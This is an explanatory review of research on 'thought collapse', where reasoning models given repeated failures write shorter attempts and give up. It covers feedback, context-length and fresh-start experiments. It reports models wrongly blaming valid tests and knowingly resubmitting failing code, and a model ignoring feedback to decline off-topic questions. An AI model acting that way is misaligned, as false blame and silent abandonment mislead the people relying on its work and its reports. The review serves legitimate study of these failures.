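# Thought collapse in reasoning models: shorter attempts, abandoned problem-solving and blaming the test environment

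## What thought collapse is

Thought collapse is a pattern in language models that fail at a hard task several times in a row. Later attempts get shorter and contain fewer ideas, and sometimes the model stops working on the problem or blames the failure on faulty tests. Zhao, Luo and colleagues named this pattern in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026).

In one of their transcripts, the task was to write a program that finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others within a fixed running time. The usual solution is Dijkstra's algorithm, but the researchers had first trained the small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to suppress its knowledge of that algorithm. The model submitted a slower method, Bellman–Ford, and was told only that the program had timed out after two seconds. In round 3, it correctly worked out why Bellman–Ford was too slow.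 It also found the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, which is to continue each time from the nearest unprocessed point, but mistook this for an algorithm that solves a different problem and dropped it. By round 10, it had concluded that "the problem's time complexity requirement is incorrect". It began round 20, the last, with "Okay, I'm done trying" and gave Bellman–Ford again.

The requirement was valid. The same model met it in round 4 of another trial, in which it received an explanation after each failed submission.

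### The signs

Thought collapse has three signs. Outputs get shorter from round to round, and they contain fewer candidate ideas. An early attempt may weigh several kinds of algorithm or ways of storing the data, while a late one tends to be brief and generic. Some models then abandon the problem or blame the failure on something outside their own solution. Zhao and colleagues treat abandonment and blame as the extreme form, so a series of attempts can show thought collapse without either.

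A model can abandon a problem openly, by announcing that it is stopping, or without saying so, by submitting code that it knows will fail. External attribution means blaming a failure on a fault in the tests, the task statement or the tools. The model did both in round 10 of the transcript, when it blamed the time limit and then resubmitted a program that it expected to time out.

Length is the only sign of thought collapse that is easy to measure. Zhao and colleagues plotted it round by round, but they describe the loss of ideas and the blaming of the tests from reading transcripts. Length is also ambiguous, because a model that has understood its mistake and needs to change one line will write little. A short attempt is a sign of collapse only if the model is exploring less while the problem is still unsolved.

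### Reasoning models, rounds and feedback

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. A token is a word or a piece of one. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, "Floyd" is a single token, while "Dijkstra" starts with the token "D".

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that end in a correct result. In the trace, the model tries approaches, backtracks and checks its results. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on a set of mathematics problems with its reasoning mode on and off. It wrote an average of 8,003 tokens of reasoning per problem with the mode on, compared with 1,664 tokens for the whole response with it off. According to documentation from Anthropic,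 which develops the Claude models, the extra text helps on hard tasks because a good answer depends on intermediate work that the model would otherwise compress or skip. A shrinking trace may therefore mean that the model is doing less of this work.

A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at once, including the response it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to a working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text on which the model trained. The window fills up during a conversation because each response becomes part of the input for the next turn, so a model on its tenth attempt has nine failed attempts in its context. Zhao and colleagues limited the window to 32,000 tokens and allowed up to 20 rounds, which leaves an average of 1,600 tokens per round if all the earlier text is kept.

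A trial is one complete run at a task, and it starts from a new conversation that holds only the task statement. In each round, the model reasons, can try out code in a Python interpreter, and submits a program, which a test program then runs. If the submission fails, a message about the failure goes into the conversation and a new round begins, with the earlier attempts still there. The trial ends when a submission passes or the last permitted round is over.

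The message after a failure can take two forms. Verdict-only feedback reports only the failure, such as "timeout" or "wrong answer". The model can infer from a timeout that its program is too slow, but it has to find out for itself which part is slow and whether the whole approach is hopeless. Chatbot users often give even less information, which is why *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around the reply "try again" alone.

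Diagnostic feedback explains in words why the attempt failed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it came from a generative verifier, a language model that reads the failed submission and comments on it. By default, this was the same model that had written the submission. The feedback on one Bellman–Ford program was that its running time grows with the number of points times the number of links, which in a dense network means with the cube of the number of points. The instructions forbade the verifier to mention the correct solution, so this kind of diagnosis reveals less than a hint would.

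### Other uses of the word

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already used "thought collapse" in *GTR* for a problem that arises during training. They trained models that take in both images and text to play a card game and do simulated household tasks, and based the rewards only on the models' actions. The written reasoning lost its variety, until the models produced much the same thought whatever the situation. This kind of training changes the model's parameters, so the damage carries over into every later conversation. Zhao and colleagues describe a decline during use, when the parameters stay fixed and only the conversation grows. From here on, "thought collapse" means the decline during use.

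Several related phenomena have similar names. The "accuracy collapse" in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a drop to almost no correct solutions once a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi passes a certain size. The drop is between easier and harder puzzles, not between early and late attempts. The "reasoning collapse" in *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) happens within one answer and often makes it longer, because the model repeats the same words or steps until it reaches the output limit. Model collapse, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) traces to work by Shumailov and colleagues, is the decay of models trained on text from other models. *Context Collapse* (2026) applies this idea to a single long output that gradually becomes incoherent as the model builds on its own text.

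### Candidate explanations

Zhao and colleagues found that diagnostic feedback keeps outputs longer, but this doesn't explain why they shrink without it. There are at least seven possible explanations, and several could be true at once. They predict different ways to restore the model's effort.

The simplest explanation is that the model runs out of ideas because it lacks the one it needs. Missing knowledge must be part of the explanation in the Dijkstra task, since the same model solved the task in all 128 trials before the researchers suppressed the algorithm. But it explains only why attempts fail, not why they get shorter, since a model could keep producing long wrong answers. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, a hint about the solution should help a great deal, and an account of what went wrong should help very little.

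A lack of diagnosis may explain some of this behavior, since a model told only "timeout" cannot easily tell a small slip from a dead end and may reasonably suspect the tests. But a correct diagnosis is sometimes not enough. In the transcript above, the model had diagnosed the fault itself by round 3 but still failed. In another failed trial on the same task, a verifier gave the model explanations, and it still ended on Bellman–Ford and suspected that the task statement contained a mistake. Two transcripts are too few to establish how often this happens.

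Failed attempts may also do harm just by remaining in the model's context. A language model continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation of a string of failures may be another failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea by having models keep a running sum over many turns and editing the conversation history to include more or fewer wrong sums. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made at turn 100, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking is also a reasoning model. But the test measured mistakes, not effort, so a reasoning model might still put in less effort after failures without making more mistakes. If the presence of past failures reduces effort, deleting them should restore it, even when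 the model learns nothing new about the problem.

That remedy would work equally well if the cause were simply the length of the context. Rodionov and colleagues gave models a problem after long passages of Shakespeare, or after one earlier, unrelated problem, with no report of failure. Reasoning traces still shrank by up to 74 percent, mostly after the model had reached a first answer, where it would normally double-check. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash Preview on graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell only from 89.6 to 88.7 percent. Shorter outputs alone are therefore weak evidence that repeated failure has had any effect. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to compare a context full of failures with an equally long one that contains none. A long context could also shorten later rounds by leaving them little room in the context window.

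Habits from training may also contribute to thought collapse. Reinforcement learning often gives the model one attempt per problem, so it gets no practice responding to rejection. Liu and colleagues found that after such single-attempt training, a model gave exactly the same answer in all five turns in about 70 percent of the cases it failed. Round 20 of the Dijkstra transcript closely resembles this behavior, but the earlier rounds resemble it less. A model with only this habit would repeat itself from the second attempt on, whereas thought collapse starts from attempts that still vary.

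Some models write as if they were frustrated. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) set impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer, usually in neutral words. Another model scored each response for expressed distress from 0 to 10. The average for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth, and its responses included "I give up". In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report preliminary evidence that bare rejection also makes this model more likely to break rules, which suggests that whatever produces the words can affect behavior. They call such states "functional" to leave open whether the model feels anything. Frustration does not easily explain thought collapse in general, because Soligo and colleagues saw strong distress in under 1 percent of cases outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.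 The models with almost none included Qwen, the family of the model in the Dijkstra transcript.

Finally, stopping may be sensible. If a model has no realistic chance of solving a problem, more reasoning only wastes time and money. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes training models to abort futile reasoning. The most common kind in its data, at 57 to 68 percent depending on difficulty, was an apparently coherent derivation with subtle errors, and an honest "I could not solve this" would be better than that. But a sensible stop would include such an admission. In round 10 of the Dijkstra transcript, the model instead declared the task faulty and presented a program it knew to be too slow as its final answer. The task instructions may have contributed to this, because they required the model to submit code and mentioned no way to decline. A model with nothing left to try could follow them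 only by submitting something that would fail.

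## Experiments that change the feedback

One way to test whether a lack of diagnosis causes thought collapse is to change only the message the model receives after a failed submission. Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after suppressing one algorithm at a time. The model received the verdict alone, the verdict with an explanation from a copy of itself, or the verdict with an explanation from DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model that retained the algorithms.

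### Recovery with and without a verifier

The April 2026 version of the paper and a later revision report different figures. The recovery rate is the share of trials in which the model finds the suppressed algorithm, and coverage is the share of algorithms that it finds in at least one trial.

| Who explains the failure | Recovery rate, April | Recovery rate, revised | Coverage, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
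| Nobody | 9.5% | 20.5% | 50% |
| The model itself | 21.8% | 30.1% | 50% |
| A stronger model | 34.8% | 36.6% | 50% |

Explanations raised the recovery rate in both versions, but the gain from self-verification fell from 12.3 points to 9.6. The two sets of rates are not directly comparable because the April experiments covered 10 algorithms and had higher limits than the revision, allowing 30 rounds and a window of 60,000 tokens.

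In the revised figures, the model succeeded more often with a verifier, but its coverage, the share of algorithms it found, did not change. The April results for individual algorithms look similar. The model found the same five with no verifier and with itself as verifier. The stronger verifier added only Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, and the model found it in 2 of 128 trials. The model never found four of the algorithms in any condition.

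The gain varied widely between problems. For Gray codes, which order binary strings so that neighbors differ in one digit, recovery rose from 22.7 percent to 70.3 percent with self-verification and to 87.5 percent with the stronger verifier. For Bellman–Ford, it rose from 2.3 percent to 15.6 percent with self-verification and to 72.7 percent with the stronger verifier, so most of the gain required the stronger verifier.

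The April version's list of findings says that removing the verifier "causes 'thought collapse'", and its abstract gives the verifier "a critical role" in sustaining reasoning. Its later analysis says more cautiously that the results suggest diagnosis helps to sustain exploration. The causal claim is reasonable for the verifier as a whole, since outputs got shorter when the researchers removed it. But the comparison cannot show which part of the verifier matters, and the equal coverage in the revised figures makes the verifier's role look smaller.

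### What self-verification adds

The stronger verifier may have revealed some information about the solution, although it was told not to mention it, because a model that can identify the right algorithm can also identify which faults are worth pointing out. A copy of the solver has no such information to pass on. Yet outputs stayed longer over the rounds with its explanations than with the bare verdict, and in the revised version the explanations raised the recovery rate by about half. The model could evidently work out more about its failures than it did when it received only a verdict.

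This is evidence that thought collapse isn't caused by missing knowledge alone or by context length alone. The verifier's explanations make the conversation longer, so if length were the only cause, outputs should have shrunk faster with a verifier.

However, a verifier changes several things at once. It is prompted to explain why the submission fails, which assumes the submission is at fault. After reading such an explanation in every round, a model has less reason to blame the tests, even if the explanation is wrong. This assumption could explain why Zhao and colleagues noticed less blaming of outside causes in transcripts with a verifier. The verifier also adds text to the conversation and uses extra computation on every failure.

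Further control conditions would separate these effects:

- A short message stating that the tests are valid and the program is wrong would test the presupposition without any diagnosis.
- An explanation of some other failed program, similar in length, would show whether the content has to be correct.
- A neutral prompt, asking whether the fault lies in the program, the tests or the task statement, would provide a diagnosis without deciding in advance who is to blame.
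- Extra tokens for the model without a verifier, spent on longer reflection or on more trials, would equalize the computation.

### Trials with a self-verifier

The revised version prints two transcripts of the Dijkstra task with self-verification. In one, from the trial mentioned earlier, the model writes "I give up" in round 1 and calls the request flawed, but it succeeds in round 4. Repeated failure cannot have caused the round 1 statement, because the model had not yet received a verdict on any submission. In the other transcript, the model still blames the problem statement in round 20, after a long series of explanations.

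The April version prints a different pair, including a trial that succeeded after 13 rounds. The first explanation in that trial pointed to a slow list operation, and the model began replacing it but kept an approach that was too slow anyway. By round 5, the model was considering a list of points sorted by distance, and the verifier pointed out that adding and removing entries took too long. In round 10, the model scanned all the points for the nearest one instead, which is the right idea, but its program chose the starting point every time. The verifier identified this bug and traced it to a wrong distance in the worked example, and the model fixed it in round 13.

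In the April trial that failed, the first program sorted the points again at every step, and the verifier correctly objected that this was too slow. If the program sorted by distance, it was close to Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses a simple scan instead of sorting. But the verifier explained only what was wrong with the program, and the model dropped the idea in the next round. Its reasoning in rounds 15 and 25 began with almost the same sentences. In round 30, it acknowledged that its code was too slow and suggested that "the problem statement has a mistake".

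A correct diagnosis can lead a model to repair a promising approach or to abandon it. An explanation that also identified the parts worth keeping might keep the model from abandoning the approach, though it would be closer to a hint.

### More rounds or more trials

In the revised version, Zhao and colleagues also found that coverage levels off within two to five rounds, and that running more trials may increase it more than allowing more rounds. They take this to mean that the first direction a model chooses matters most. If a trial starts in the wrong direction, later rounds seldom correct it, while a new trial gives the model another chance to start well.

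If they are right, thought collapse lowers the success rate less than it appears to, because most of the late, short attempts would have failed at full length too.

However, the early plateau is partly a result of how coverage is defined. An algorithm counts as found once a single trial finds it, so extra rounds that produce more successes on the same algorithm can raise the recovery rate without raising coverage. The April version reports that successful trials tended to run for more rounds with a verifier than without one, which suggests that some later rounds are useful.

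The April transcripts also fit this interpretation poorly, because the trial that succeeded began with a queue-based method far from the solution, while the one that failed may have begun close to it. Two trials are too few to settle the question, and a better test would assign the first approach at random and measure how much the outcome depends on it.

### Wrong and empty explanations

Other researchers have run some of the missing controls on different tasks. They measured success and sometimes repetition, but not how output length changes from round to round, so their results are only indirect evidence about thought collapse.

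Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested whether an error message has to be the correct one to help. They gave models difficult theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For each theorem, they took one failed proof and sampled four new attempts under each condition, with or without that proof in the prompt. The error message was either the correct one or one from another problem. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specializes in proofs. The table gives the number of theorems each model proved at least once, out of 167 for Qwen and 137 for DeepSeek-Prover.

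| Error message | Qwen, failed proof shown | Qwen, proof not shown | DeepSeek-Prover, failed proof shown | DeepSeek-Prover, proof not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 33 | 14 | 35 |
| Correct | 40 | 41 | 12 | 30 |
| From another problem, unmatched | 26 | 39 | 16 | 32 |
| From another problem, similar type and length | 27 | 47 | 12 | 32 |

When the failed proof was in view, the correct message more than doubled the number of problems Qwen solved and clearly beat a wrong one. Most of this gain came from 50 problems in which the failed proof had a specific, easily fixed fault, the use of syntax from an older version of Lean. Qwen solved 25 of these with the correct message, 15 with a similar wrong one and 8 with none. On the remaining problems, the differences were small and uncertain. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the correct message, perhaps because it could not produce the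 current names of the functions that the messages flagged as unknown.

Li and Li also let the models fail up to 64 times in a row, on 11 problems each. Qwen succeeded in 44.5 percent of these runs with correct messages, about 23 percent with failed proofs alone, and 21 percent with similar wrong messages, so extra text alone did not help over long runs. But repair with correct messages did no better than starting every attempt afresh.

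Experiments with small code models give mixed evidence on whether the content of feedback matters. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases selected because eight earlier programs had all failed. The models saw a failed program with either facts from running it or generic statements in the same layout. They solved 26 cases with the facts and 11 with the generic statements. But the generic statements did better in a small separate sample, and the models also solved 26 cases when they tried again without seeing the failed program or any feedback.

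Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found no measurable benefit from the content of the feedback. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models had up to eight retries on each of 378 Python tasks. From smallest to largest, they solved 68.8, 73.5 and 81.0 percent with real test output, and 68.8, 70.9 and 80.2 percent when told only that their program was incorrect. The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement with İşcan, who kept only cases still unsolved after eight attempts, while Verma included many that a model can solve just by trying again.

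In another condition of Verma's experiment, which resembles self-verification, models had to explain the failure in prose before rewriting their programs. Almost identical retries became about a third less common than with test output alone. The instruction changed how the models searched, as the self-verifier did in the Dijkstra experiments, but here success rose by less than two points at most, and the models wrote two to three times as many tokens.

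### What a useful explanation contains

A specific message usually helps a model make a single repair. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B translating programs from C to Rust. After a compiler error, the model either saw the compiler's message or received no text while the system only made the failed continuation less likely. Across 81 failures, showing the message raised the success rate by 17.3 percentage points, to 44.4 percent. The replication study *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) also got its best results from test output, with 66.6 percent of programs repaired in one step, although simple feedback remained competitive.

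An explanation may also help more than an example of the failure. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), one language model reviewed programs and a second revised them. In ten of twelve settings, revisions were better when the second model received a verdict and a diagnosis than when it received a verdict and code for generating a counterexample. However, the comparison was biased toward the diagnosis because about half to nearly three quarters of the reviews, depending on the reviewing model, contained no counterexample code, which left the second model with little more than a verdict.

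How much a critic helps depends on what it knows about how success is judged. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts at specialist tasks with detailed grading criteria. They measured the share of requirements missed in the first attempt that were fixed in the best later attempt. The share was 34.4 percent after a bare verdict, 36.8 percent after a critique from a model that did not know the criteria, and 73.8 percent when the critic knew them. Independent attempts without feedback reached 36.5 percent.

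This can be reconciled with the benefit of self-verification in the Dijkstra task, where the critic knew no more than the solver. A model can find out why a program is slow by examining it, but may have no way to guess a hidden grading requirement. Self-diagnosis should therefore help only when the model can find evidence of the fault.

How much bare verdicts help also depends on the model. In coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with bare verdicts than with independent attempts, which Yen and colleagues attribute to its ability to work out why its code failed. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points. If a lack of diagnosis contributes to thought collapse, models like Sonnet should be less prone to it on such tasks. Nobody has yet tested this by tracking their output over many failed rounds.

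### Correct feedback that goes unused

Even good feedback helps only if the model acts on it. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It judged that 44 percent of the revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34 percent addressed some of it, and 22 percent addressed none. On the coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48 percent of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6 percent, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

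A model can also ignore the feedback while continuing to work. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was supposed to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The model was told in feedback that it should have declined, but in each later attempt it gave much the same answer and changed only the side job it recommended. It failed the same requirement five times. The model kept producing new material, so this is not thought collapse, but the problem would not have been visible from the length of its answers alone.

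The causes of this resistance remain unclear. *Feedback Friction* (2025) examined it in models including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ruled out model confidence, familiarity with the data and reasoning complexity as explanations. Changing how the models sampled their answers improved results only modestly.

In small models, a failed attempt may influence the next one more than the error message does. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six models that use software tools by writing out commands. Once a failed command and its error message were in the transcript, the models repeated the command exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none beforehand. Most of this effect came from the presence of the command, while the content of the error message had a small effect that sometimes went in the wrong direction. A better explanation of the error may therefore do little for such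 models while the failed command remains in the context.

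## Experiments that leave failures in the context or clear them

A failed attempt that stays in the conversation informs the model, but it also lengthens the context and gives the model something to imitate. To separate these effects, researchers have planted errors in conversations, deleted failed attempts, and added text unrelated to failure. Most of these experiments measured accuracy or repetition rather than effort.

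### Planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task to be as easy as possible. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The model needed no plan and no knowledge from training, so any mistake was in execution. Even so, with its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of runs.

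Accuracy in individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Part of the decline was due to length, because accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the researchers had removed every error from the history. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. An early wrong total did not by itself make later turns count as wrong, because each turn was scored on whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total.

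Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less affected by errors in their history. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors still affect larger models because these models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text.

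Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns. Removing older turns suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. For a model searching for an algorithm, it would also remove the record of which approaches had failed.

A single wrong value can also persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, number the records in a long list as it processed them. Serval raised one number in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run. Accurate outside information can therefore override a bad history, at least when it supplies the exact value the model needs.

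The same counter could fail without any planted error. The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps without interference, but when Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs.

### Why reasoning does not always protect a model

With their reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed earlier reasoning traces from the conversation, so the models could think about each turn independently. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

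This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that past failures cause thought collapse in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model from the same family. The difference between the tasks may explain this. In the running-sum task, the model can carry out the correct procedure and has all the data, so it can safely ignore its earlier answers. In the Dijkstra task, it has to search for a procedure. Its last program is the natural place to start, and the feedback is about that program.

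Experiments on harder problems support this explanation. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with or without wrong draft solutions in the prompt. The drafts came from the strongest open-weight models on each task, and the researchers told the 11 models to check each draft before writing a new solution. They kept only problems that the models supplying the drafts solved some of the time.

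The table shows accuracy in percent on two of the eight tasks. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four given numbers to make 24. AIME is a mathematics competition, and its figures come from only ten problems with 16 answers each.

| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Game of 24 | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
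| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2024 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The Qwen3 models, which were unaffected in the running-sum task, lost more than half their accuracy in the Game of 24. The wrong drafts seem to have made the models more likely to repeat the same mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of the arithmetic expressions and found that solutions written after a wrong draft resembled it more than solutions written without one did. Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. Some models, such as OpenReasoning-Nemotron, recovered when they had recognized the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

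This could explain why a model keeps returning to Bellman–Ford after working out that the method is too slow. It is a weaker explanation for why the model writes less, since a model can stick with a bad approach and still discuss it at length. The effect was also much smaller in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it may matter mainly for weaker models like the one in the Dijkstra transcripts.

A failure may do less harm while the model is still reasoning than after the model has given its answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied failures within a single trace. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

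A model's earlier behavior can also carry over into its later responses. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question the same and varied what Llama 3.1 had done just before it. Refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) carried over more strongly than invented facts. Giving up resembles refusing, so abandoning one round might make a model more likely to abandon the next, but the experiment did not test this.

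A few short answers in the history might lead to more short answers in the same way, even if the earlier ones weren't failures. When Sinha and colleagues deleted the step-by-step reasoning from the earlier turns of models without a reasoning mode, the models stopped reasoning in later turns as well. Qwen3's reasoning models should be less prone to this, because they were trained to reason even when the history contains no reasoning.

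### Repeated commands in small agents

The small models in *Feedback That Backfires* became more likely to write a command after seeing it fail. In that experiment, the situations were fixed and the researcher had written the failed commands. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions in a simulated office, with up to six steps for each of 24 tasks, such as setting a reminder or saving a file.

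The model solved 42 percent of the tasks when the failed commands and their error messages were left in the transcript, and 31 percent of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. In one run, it correctly converted 88 kilometers to miles, then tried to save the result with a command the system could not accept. It sent the same command in all five remaining steps.

The experiment compared this standard arrangement with several alternatives. A run counted as a loop if it used up all its steps and repeated an action.

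| Treatment of the failed command | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Left in place, with an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deleted along with the error message | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replaced by a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Left in place, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |

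Deleting the failure produced by far the most repetition. The model always chose the most likely next token, so it issued the same command again when its context was restored to what it had been before the failure. A deterministic model like this needs some change in its context to act differently. The result is weak evidence about models that choose their tokens partly at random, as most chatbots do, because they can produce a different command from the same context.

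When the model was told not to repeat a command, repetition fell from 31 to 24 percent, which could be chance. The instruction did raise the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but the experiment does not show why. Blocking repeats greatly reduced repetition but did not increase the number of solved tasks. In the file-saving task, the blocked model kept the same faulty command and added pieces of the error message to it. The model had problems besides repetition, since 18 percent of its actions were ordinary prose where the system needed a command.

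An error message that quotes the failed command can also make a model more likely to repeat it. In the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, quoting the command made an exact repeat nearly four times as likely, while Qwen2.5-0.5B showed no clear change. Repeated failure had a much larger effect. Both models were more than 20 times as likely to write a command again after it had failed twice as after it had failed once.

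This could plausibly explain why the model resubmitted an old program in the last round of the Dijkstra transcript. But all the models in this study had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and within each family the effect was weaker in the larger model. Repetition also differs from thought collapse, because an agent that sends the same command five times writes about the same amount each time. The rate of exact repeats is still useful for detection because it is easy to compute from a transcript.

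### Shorter reasoning without any failure

Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning can shrink substantially even when nothing has gone wrong. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens when given the problem alone and 17,404 when an unrelated problem came first. Its accuracy fell from 74.5 to 67.0 percent. With a long passage of Shakespeare instead of the unrelated problem, it averaged 16,415 tokens and its accuracy was 67.8 percent.

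Even a few hundred tokens of unrelated text could shorten this model's reasoning by 18 percent on easier problems. Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, wrote slightly more on the olympiad problems when another problem came first.

The researchers tested how the context shortens reasoning by removing the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces and letting the model write the ending again. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases when the prompt contained no unrelated text, and in 46 percent when it contained 16,000 tokens of unrelated text. With the unrelated text, the share of endings containing "alternatively" fell from 17 to 5 percent, and the share containing "wait" fell from 11 to 5 percent. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the surrounding context must have caused the difference.

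Adding unrelated text to the context also raised the model's stated confidence. When Qwen3-32B rated reasoning it had produced without unrelated text, it gave the highest confidence score in 62 percent of cases. When the researchers added the unrelated text and asked it to rate the same reasoning, the figure rose to 90 percent.

A conversation with nine failed attempts is also a long context, so the same mechanism could shorten the tenth attempt. It could reduce the number of ideas too, since models use "alternatively" to introduce another approach. Greater confidence in a wrong solution might make a model quicker to blame the tests, although nobody has checked this. Context length could therefore produce all three signs of thought collapse, even if the failures themselves had no effect.

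The verifier experiments suggest that length is not the only cause. An experimenter could measure how much length contributes by replacing the failed rounds with solved problems of the same length.

Attempts to reverse the shortening show that length and quality can come apart:

- A prompt asking for maximum effort made little difference. With either prompt, unrelated text cut the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b by 51 percent.
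- Further training on examples with irrelevant text restored the length almost completely in a version of Olmo 3 7B, which then wrote 2,806 tokens with unrelated text and 2,869 without it. Accuracy was still lower with the text, at 93.8 percent compared with 96.1.
- Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning helped more once the unrelated text was gone. Gemma 4 31B improved from 67.0 to 68.3 percent with the text still in view, and to 71.8 percent without it.

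Making a model write more may therefore hide thought collapse without curing it.

### Debugging decay and fresh starts

If a history of failures or a long context harms performance, clearing the conversation should help. Adnan and Kuhn (2025) tested this in *The Debugging Decay Index*, which measures how quickly models stop making progress on faulty code. They ran 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The models attempted each problem once, then had up to five rounds of debugging.

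Their measure of effectiveness comes from Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*. For each attempt, it divides the number of problems solved on that attempt by the number that were still unsolved before it. Adnan and Kuhn fitted these values with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here, E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, t is the number of debugging attempts since then, and λ is the rate of decay. The fitted rates ranged from 0.12 for Llama 2 7B to 1.33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the study's own standard, the fit was excellent for 13 models, good for one and poor for three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything within two attempts, which left too few points for a curve. With at most six points per model, a close fit is only weak evidence that the decay is exponential.

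The curve gives a rule for when to intervene. To find the point at which effectiveness has fallen by θ percent, one calculates

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

and rounds up. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a λ of 1.11, effectiveness has halved after one debugging attempt and fallen by 80 percent after two. For Codestral 22B, with a λ of 0.34, the same losses take three and five attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn then gave nine models six attempts per problem. The models either kept debugging in one conversation or started fresh at the 50 or 80 percent point. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

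| Model | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
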